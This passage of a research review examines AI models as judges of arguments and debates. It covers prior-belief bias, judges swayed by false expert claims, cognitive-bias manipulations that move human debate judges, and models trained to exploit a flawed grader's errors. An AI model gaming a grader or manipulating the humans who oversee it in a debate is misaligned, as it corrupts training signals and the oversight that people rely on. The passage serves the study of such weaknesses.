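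One example is an argument presented as deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three experts gave between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 to the critique that the first premise already contains an "ought", because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique, that the second premise hides the moral claim because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones, received between 0.95 and 1.

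Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength because it matched a familiar complaint, that someone has hidden a moral claim in the premises. The model didn't check whether the complaint applied to that premise. Fallacy detectors make a similar mistake when they flag a sound argument because it has the same form as a fallacy.

The test, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't always agree, a perfect judge would score about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two smaller tests, one of logical consistency and one of decision theory. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the combined index with 73.6, against an estimated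 ceiling of 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year.

This is good evidence that models can get better at judging arguments. It doesn't show that the best models could now judge a whole debate, because LMCA presents one critique of one text, with no earlier turns to remember. One researcher rated nearly all the critiques, and in the 2025 version she rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This helps catch oversights, but it could also bring the human standard a little closer to the models'.

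Results on newer models also need the correction for chance. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the strongest models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions to chatbots, the share of judgements that matched was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance, so a developer who read only the first number would greatly overestimate the judge.

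*ArgBench* (2026) finds that even the best models it tested still have much room for improvement in rating the quality of arguments. One model, Mistral 22B, tended to choose the middle of the scale. The paper suggests that ratings are partly subjective because quality depends on the audience, which is another reason to tell a grader what kind of quality to look for.

### Grading the conclusion instead of the argument

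A model's ratings of arguments can mostly agree with people's and still be biased by the model's prior beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, most of them small, to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. One model gave the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1, but gave it a 6 when "can" was changed to "cannot". Neither sentence contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

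All 15 models had this bias, and telling them to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed didn't remove it. In 88% of the explanations for bare assertions that scored 5 or more, the model acknowledged that the argument had no evidence but gave it a high score anyway, often because the claim was true. This is another case in which a model identifies a fault without acting on it.

Higher scores might be justified when the claims are true. To exclude that possibility, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on about 1,000 documents praising him. Before training, the model rated "Soriel Anvik is smart" 1 out of 7 and a strong argument against him 7. Afterwards, it rated them 6 and 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Since there are no facts about an invented person, the change must have come from what the model had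 learned to believe.

In Bayesian terms, the models confuse how likely a conclusion is with how much an argument supports it. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 95% chance of being true, and the first argument merely repeats the claim. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance stays at 95%. The second argument is for a claim that starts at 5%, and it offers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or a chance of about 34%. The second argument is far stronger, but a judge that scores arguments by how likely their conclusions are will score the first higher.

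A grader that favours arguments for its own view would accept bad arguments for that view and mark down good evidence against it. A model trained on its scores might resist pressure well, but it would also learn to reject evidence that should change its view.

Zahraei and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 model through its training. For false claims, the scores for the true and false versions differed by an average of 2.44 points after fine-tuning and 3.29 after DPO. In the separate study of sycophancy across training stages, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to capitulate. Preference training may therefore have made the model keep its answers partly by making it favour its own beliefs more, but nobody has tested this directly.

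Judges also respond to cues that have nothing to do with the argument. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave models the author's age, among other details. Gender had no systematic effect on their judgements. Age had a strong effect, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned it, so reading a judge's explanations is not a reliable way to find its biases.

A judge that can check the facts can still be misled. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database confirmed that a program had correctly moved all 200 rows of data. One had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, and it deferred to the expert and failed the program, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgements of answers about images about as much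 as deliberate persuasion did.

### Persuasive debaters and winning debaters

Persuasive effect and logical strength might still be correlated closely enough for a developer to use one as a measure of the other. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* tested this in a system called PERSUASIO, which uses the adapted version of Prakken's rules. It compared 13 computer science students with nine model configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up political arguments. The students and models held 192 debates about government intervention in Britain, 144 of them between two models.

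For the first ranking, 3,234 people compared four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. They made 9,702 judgements, seven for each pair of excerpts. For the second, the researchers used the winners and losers under the formal rules. In both cases a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a strength θ for each debater, so that:

P(A beats B) = e^(θ of A) / ( e^(θ of A) + e^(θ of B) )

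All nine model configurations took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness, but the formal order was very different.

| Debater | Place for perceived persuasiveness | Place under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with look-up | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with look-up | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
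| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Students took five of the top ten places in the formal ranking, and about 38% of all pairs of debaters changed order between the two rankings. The paper interprets this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing logically.

The formal ranking is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because no independent judge decided the debates. Each model decided for itself whether it had lost by conceding or withdrawing its claim. Under these rules, a model with bad arguments can avoid losing by never admitting anything, and a model with the better case will lose if it gives in as soon as its opponent pushes back. The ranking therefore measures stubbornness as well as logic, and stubbornness may matter more for language models because their willingness to concede depends heavily on their training.

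According to the paper, some models may be too deferential or too resistant, and Mistral Medium, which came second, was the only model that never debated a person. Many pairs of debaters never faced each other, and the paper reports no test of whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. The two rankings also use different material, since one is based on whole debates and the other on short excerpts.

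The ranking for perceived persuasiveness is better supported. Individual raters agreed little, with a chance-corrected score of 0.19, but groups of different ages, genders and politics produced similar rankings overall. We can conclude that people found the models' writing more persuasive than the students', but not that the models' arguments were logically worse.

### Manipulated debates and human judges

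AI safety researchers are particularly interested in whether people can judge debates. In a proposal called AI safety via debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, and that choice provides the reward for training. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its flaws. If this works, people could supervise models on questions they couldn't answer alone.

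Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the human part of this proposal with detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers wrote a plain debate for each of four stories, then made versions in which one side's arguments were rewritten to exploit a bias, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the side they thought was right. The table shows how far each manipulation moved choices towards the side that used it.

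| Manipulation | What the side did | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in technical or legal terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used one type of faulty reasoning repeatedly | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
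| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is statistically significant, but none of the four effects is significant on its own. The study therefore shows that this general kind of manipulation can work, but it does not show that fallacies in particular do.

The largest estimate is the hardest to call a bias, because the speaker in the "verbose" version gave a second relevant reason with further facts, not just more words. The judges had only the debate to judge from, so it made sense for them to give some weight to the extra evidence.

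Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six models acting as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated it otherwise. In one case, five of the six models picked the real culprit in the plain debate, but all six picked the innocent suspect after the side accusing that suspect added jargon. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to manipulations already known to work on at least one model. Typical rhetoric would probably have less effect on people, though a debater trained to win might find more effective manipulations than the researchers did.

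Recognising the manipulation may have helped people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the questions about bias after choosing, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Only 11% of the judges who saw a manipulated debate could name the type of manipulation.

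People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But each story kept the same order in every version, with that side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories themselves. The judges were right only about half the time overall, and rhetoric probably has more influence when the evidence leaves people so unsure.

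Supporters of debate could reasonably object that this study compares manipulated debates with plain ones, but not with what a developer would use instead, such as a single model arguing for its answer without an opponent. If rhetoric moved people by 20 points when nobody replied to it, a shift of 8.6 points would be a success for debate. Liu and colleagues don't consider debate hopeless, and they cite earlier experiments in which it helped judges who lacked expertise or information. They suggest giving judges a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, as some researchers have proposed for courts. In their data, people who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation, but the study didn't test whether telling people to look for such evidence would help.

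### Emotional wording and human labels

Developers usually check a model's judgements against labels from people, so people's consistent mistakes become part of the standard. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) studied one source of such mistakes, emotional language. They had models add it to fallacious arguments from the LOGIC collection without changing the reasoning. For example, one argument concludes that ferrets make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version adds an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them dart around.

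The emotional versions lowered people's accuracy at detecting fallacies by 5.5% and their F1 score for naming them by 14.5%. Both are relative changes, so someone who would have spotted 80 of 100 fallacies would instead spot about 76. People who sensed fear or sadness in an argument did worse than those who sensed no emotion, though this is only a correlation. The emotional arguments seemed only slightly more convincing than the originals, so a developer who checked only whether people found them more convincing would have missed most of the problem.

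These effects are modest, and human labels are still useful. But developers shouldn't assume the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a human rater. If raters miss more fallacies in emotional arguments, a model trained on their labels will learn to miss them too, and its score against those labels will improve as it does. To avoid this, developers could have people label a plain version of each argument, then use the same label for the emotional version after someone has checked that the reasoning is unchanged.

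How developers put the question to raters probably matters too. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed much better about the parts of an argument than about who had won, and PERSUASIO's raters agreed least about which speaker was more persuasive. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different raters and measures, but the results support asking people specific questions, such as whether a reason is relevant, rather than asking for an overall verdict.

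### Training against a flawed grader

Expert labels can improve a grader considerably. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 27B on LMCA's expert ratings. They measured how often it ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, weighting larger mistakes more heavily. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement remained when they reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't merely learned the style of good ones.

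Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques written by models. In one test, the experts had scored 58 such critiques at 0.1 or lower out of 1. The untrained model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high.

A grader's mistakes become more serious when another model is trained to maximise its scores. Suppose a model writes eight worthless critiques and the grader picks the one it scores highest. If each independently has a 29% chance of getting a top score, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.71^8, or about 94%. Training would then reward that critique and make similar ones more likely.

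The trained grader is much safer, but its true error rate could be about 5% even though it made no mistakes on 58 critiques. At that rate, the chance that at least one of eight bad critiques gets a top score is about 34%. The 29% figure may overstate the error rate in ordinary use, because the dataset partly selected critiques that model judges tend to overrate. Training has a similar selection effect, however, because the model learns to write whatever the grader overrates. The researchers expect this kind of exploitation to be a major challenge, and they haven't yet trained a model against their judge.

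Before using a grader on conversations like the one about air filters, a developer could test it with two versions of the same argument that reach opposite conclusions. The invented figures would favour the filters in one version and count against them by the same amount in the other. A fair grader should give both versions nearly the same score. The developer would need to repeat the test during training with arguments written by the model being trained, because those are most likely to exploit the grader's mistakes.
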